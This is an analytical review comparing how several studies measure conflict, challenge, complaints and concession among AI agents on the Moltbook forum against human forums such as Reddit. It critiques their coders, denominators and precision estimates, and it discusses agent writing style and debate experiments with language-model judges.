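| Study | What counts | Unit | Denominator | Coder | Check of the labels | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Conflict: disagreeing with an earlier message | Pair of messages | All pairs | Trained classifier | None given with the results | 0.01% |
| Manik and Wang | Norm enforcement: warning or discouraging | Comment | 5,712 comments | Keyword list | None reported | Chart only |
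| Feng and colleagues | Complaint about token posts | Post | 886 posts discussing token posts | Apparently a language model | None reported for this label | 34% |
| Feng and colleagues | Conflict: insults or hostility | Comment | Comments under posts without conflict | Language model | None reported for this label | 3.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues (Reddit comparison) | Challenge: contesting an earlier message | Nested comment | 1,520 in one community | Cue list | Precision of 0.22, by a language model | 11.2% |
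| Hua and colleagues (PTT comparison) | Challenge: pushing against the opening judgment | Reply | 239 on-topic replies to gossip | Language model | Two people, 80 replies from both forums | 10.0% |

The last two rates are close only by coincidence. One is the share of nested comments in a philosophy community that contain a cue phrase, and the other is the share of replies that dispute a piece of gossip. Removing the estimated false alarms lowers the first to about 2.5% and the second to about 7%.

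### Conflict in 0.01% of relations

Zerhoudi and colleagues' classifier labelled 34.2% of message pairs as inferences (one message supports the other), 1.3% as rephrasings, 0.01% as conflicts and 64.6% as having no argumentative relation.

Ramon Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues built the classifier in 2021 from human arguments, including the US2016 corpus of election debates and Reddit comments. Its F1, averaged over the relations, was 0.70 on US2016 and 0.61 on radio debates it hadn't seen. Zerhoudi and colleagues don't report checking the classifier on agent text, so we don't know its recall for conflict on Moltbook. They also don't report a figure from it for a human forum, so the 0.01% has no baseline.

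Poor recall could hide most of the conflict on Moltbook, but it would have to be extremely poor to explain the whole difference from the other studies. If 2.5% of comments really disagreed with the message they answered, an observed rate of 0.01% would mean the classifier had found only one conflict in 250, a recall of 0.4%. The newspaper-trained classifier found 4% of concessions on ChangeMyView, and at that recall the true conflict rate on Moltbook would be 0.25%.

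Differences in definition and unit of analysis probably explain some of the remaining gap. Zhang and colleagues count a comment that asks for a source as a challenge, but it needn't be a conflict, since it asserts nothing incompatible with the post. The classifier was also trained on pairs of short propositions, while a Moltbook comment often makes several points and may dispute the post in only one of them.

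The 64.6% doesn't mean that two thirds of comments are irrelevant, because a question, a joke or a thank-you can respond to a post without supporting or opposing it. Zerhoudi and colleagues also cite low word overlap as evidence that comments ignore posts, but they report the overlap as 3.2% in one place and 0.69% in another. Their measure divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined, so it is low whenever the texts differ greatly in length. A comment with 30 distinct words, all taken from a post with 120, would score only 25%.

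### Warnings and complaints

Manik and Wang define norm enforcement as a warning against what a post suggests doing, which is one kind of challenge. Their keywords include "unsafe", "risky" and "don't do this". A comment that disputes a fact falls into the "other" category, which holds most comments. Norm enforcement was more common under posts that contained instructions than under other posts, but Manik and Wang show the size of the difference only in a chart.

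The topic of the post may explain part of this difference. A post counts as instructional if it contains even one cue such as "run", "use" or "should", as 18.4% did. Comments about running a script will often mention a risk, whether they warn against the script or praise it for avoiding that risk, and the two can't be distinguished by keywords.

Manik and Wang also collected few comments, only 5,712 for 39,026 posts, or about one for every seven posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected about five per post. Manik and Wang's smaller archive probably missed most comments, and we don't know whether the missing ones contained fewer warnings.

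The complaint rate in *MoltNet* is high mainly because it is calculated only from posts that were already discussing the subject of the complaints. Automated posts for minting a token called mbc-20 made up 57.2% of the posts in the dataset. Feng and colleagues looked for reactions in communities whose descriptions had nothing to do with tokens. They found 886 posts that discussed the minting posts in ordinary language, and classified 217 as strong complaints and 88 as soft ones, such as "my feed is 90% JSON blobs". These 305 complaints are 34% of the 886 posts, but about 0.07% of the roughly 447,000 non-minting posts in the dataset.

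The complaints about spam are also posts to the whole community rather than replies. They don't contest any particular message, so they wouldn't count as challenges in either of the two main comparisons. Feng and colleagues reasonably interpret the complaints as agents enforcing norms, but agents can do this without replying to one another.

In a separate analysis, they had a language model label individual posts and comments for conflict. Their prompt defined conflict as insulting, confrontational or offensive language directed at someone, and excluded mere disagreement. The model labeled 3.6% of comments under posts without conflict, about 360 times the classifier's rate, even though this definition is narrower than the one Zerhoudi and colleagues use. Under posts with conflict, the share was 13.7%.

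At least one of the coders is probably wrong. An insult doesn't have to contradict a claim, but it is hard to imagine a forum where one comment in 28 is hostile and only one in 10,000 disagrees. The classifier may have missed nearly all the disagreement, or the language model may have labeled non-hostile comments as hostile. With a specificity of 96.4%, it would label 3.6% of comments hostile on a forum with no hostility. A constant false-positive rate wouldn't explain the rise to 13.7%, although threads about scams or attacks might contain more language that the model mislabels as hostile.

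### A cue list that finds more challenges among agents

The cue list can even make agents look more contentious than people. The two philosophy communities have similar rates of matches, but dividing the published counts for another pair by their nested comments gives 23% in Moltbook's "ponderings" community and 8% on r/Showerthoughts, its Reddit counterpart. The average over all five pairs is about 13% on Moltbook and 8% on Reddit.

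After correcting for precision, challenges are more common on average on Reddit than on Moltbook, the reverse of what the raw matches suggest. If 22% of the Moltbook matches and 66% of the Reddit matches are real challenges, the averages become 2.8% and 5.5%. The ponderings and Showerthoughts communities have nearly equal rates, at about 5% each. The individual figures are rough because only 50 items were checked per platform.

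Precision does not measure missed challenges. After correcting for precision, about 38 of the 171 matches in Moltbook's philosophy community would be real, or 2.5% of its nested comments. Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 reread 40 unflagged comments from each platform, and it found challenges in 15% of those from Moltbook and 22.5% of those from Reddit. If 15% of the philosophy community's other 1,349 nested comments were challenges, there would be about 200 more, and the true rate would be 16%. That estimate is probably much too high, because the 40 comments were deliberately hard cases, but it shows that the 11.2% match rate is a poor guide to the true rate, even within one community.

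### How agents write

Differences in writing style can cause more coding errors for one group than another. In an invented example, a Moltbook comment reads, "Great insight! Running that script as root is risky, though." The comment warns the author but contains none of the challenge cues on the list. The word "risky" would match Manik and Wang's keywords. A coder that gives weight to the opening might label the comment as agreement.

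Agents have a reputation for politeness, but how often they write this way is less clear. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compared 64,369 Moltbook comments with 179,158 Reddit comments from five matched communities. The first three rows of the table give shares of all words, so they already account for Moltbook comments being longer.

| In comments | Moltbook compared with Reddit |
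|---|---|
| Politeness markers | 68% lower |
| Hedges | 47% lower |
| Anger words | 81% lower |
| Exclamation rate | 246% higher |
| Words per comment | 74 against 45 |

Agents thus use fewer conventional politeness markers than people. They may still praise before disagreeing, since enthusiastic praise needn't contain words like "please" or "sorry", and the exclamation marks suggest a lot of enthusiasm. But researchers should measure how often praise precedes an objection on each forum before attributing a difference in coded rates to such praise.

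The scarcity of anger words is a clearer problem for classifiers trained on human quarrels, which may treat anger as a sign of disagreement. Low hedging could cause the opposite error, since a coder may read a flat contradiction as harsher than the same point with "maybe" in front of it. Goyal and colleagues didn't test any coder for these errors, but they showed that a program can tell Moltbook texts from Reddit texts with 95.2% accuracy. The two groups therefore differ enough in style that a coder could make different errors on each.

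Errors may also cluster by author. In that study, the most active 1% of accounts wrote 47.7% of the Moltbook material, compared with 13.5% on Reddit. Individual agents were also much easier to recognize by their writing than individual people. If one prolific agent opens every comment with the same compliment, a coder that misreads it will repeat the mistake thousands of times. A validation sample that leaves out this agent won't reveal the error.

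Formulaic agreement can also look like repair. In Zhang and colleagues' sample of 100 challenges on Moltbook, eight authors returned to the thread. The language models coding the threads rated four of these returns as substantive repairs and three as generic acknowledgements, self-promotion or jokes, and they disagreed about the eighth.

Some differences in style come from what the agents talk about, so a better coder wouldn't remove them. Huo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *What Software Engineering Looks Like to AI Agents?*, compared 4,968 technology posts on Moltbook with 5,211 posts on GitHub Discussions, where developers talk about software projects. The agents hedged less, but they also gave fewer details about their software environment, failures and how to reproduce them. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) similarly found that agents often turn a topic into a discussion of AI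 identity or meaning, while people respond to particular situations. Readers can find far fewer definite claims to correct in a reflection on the nature of memory than in a post that reports an error message.

### A coder told to ignore politeness

One way to reduce errors from style is to tell the coder to disregard it. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had committees of two or three language models debate 50 opinion questions. After each reply, the model that wrote it rated its agreement with the message it was answering on a four-point scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a model from another company, then rated the reply on the same scale without seeing the first rating.

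The judge is instructed to ignore politeness, identify the central position of the earlier message and decide whether the reply supports it overall, without counting agreeing and disagreeing sentences. Its ratings matched the debaters' own labels in 82% to 92% of replies. A person who checked 50 of the ratings accepted 43, for a kappa of 0.80, though reviewing existing labels may produce higher agreement than coding from scratch.

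The rule deals with compliments but can hide real challenges. In a debate on whether university matters more for boys than for girls, a model called Inkling rejected the idea and described education as a fundamental right. GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with the conclusion but disputed two of the reasons, including the claim about rights. It labelled its reply "strongly agree", which fits the scale because both models reject the idea. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the reply would be a challenge because it contests the truth of part of the earlier message, but under net push it would be an alignment.

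Inkling then conceded the point about rights but kept its answer, so its reply is a partial concession. Yet Inkling ended the reply by describing its original stance as "fortified rather than weakened". A coder would find the concession by comparing Inkling's two statements of its position, but not by looking for phrases of surrender.

Qian also varied the debaters' instructions. Friendly instructions produced strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies, and instructions to stress-test every position reduced it to between 10% and 19%. The models and questions were the same, so the instructions alone can change a rate by more than 60 percentage points. Two samples of Moltbook accounts whose owners had given them different instructions wouldn't be comparable, even with more accurate coding.

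### Models and people outside Moltbook

Conversational grounding is how speakers establish that they understand each other. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2024), Omar Shaikh and colleagues had models write turns in existing human dialogues and compared these with the turns people had written. The models produced fewer grounding acts, such as asking for clarification, acknowledging what the other person said and asking follow-up questions. Training on human preferences reduced these acts further. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), also by Shaikh and others, found that models initiated clarification a third as often as people and made follow-up requests a sixteenth as often.

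These results matter for challenge rates because some coding methods, including Zhang and colleagues' cue list, count requests for clarification as challenges. Under such a method, a group that seldom asks for clarification will score lower on challenge even if it disputes claims as often as other groups. But the models in these studies were assistants or stand-ins for one speaker in a dialogue, and agents on a forum may ask for clarification more or less often.

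For concession, the difference may be in the opposite direction, with models conceding more often than Reddit authors. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, between 40% and 69% of the models' replies to a visible challenge contained a repair cue. Even if every repair cue below a Reddit challenge came from a returning author, only 31% of authors' returns would include one.

Models that have to answer a challenge seem to use the language of concession more often than people who choose to answer one. The comparison is imperfect because about a third of the Reddit challenges may be false, which would leave people nothing to concede. The people who return are also self-selected, and some may come back because they want to keep arguing.

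How often an apparent concession reflects a real change of position depends on the type of label. Most of the apologies that Alnasser and colleagues coded left the original claim unchanged. In Qian's two-member debates, models seldom reported strong agreement with a message that had just pushed back against them, but when they did, they usually changed their answer too. They switched in all 35 such cases where both debaters came from the same company, but in only 11 of 20 where they came from different companies. Each model gave its label and its answer in the same response, which probably made the two more consistent.
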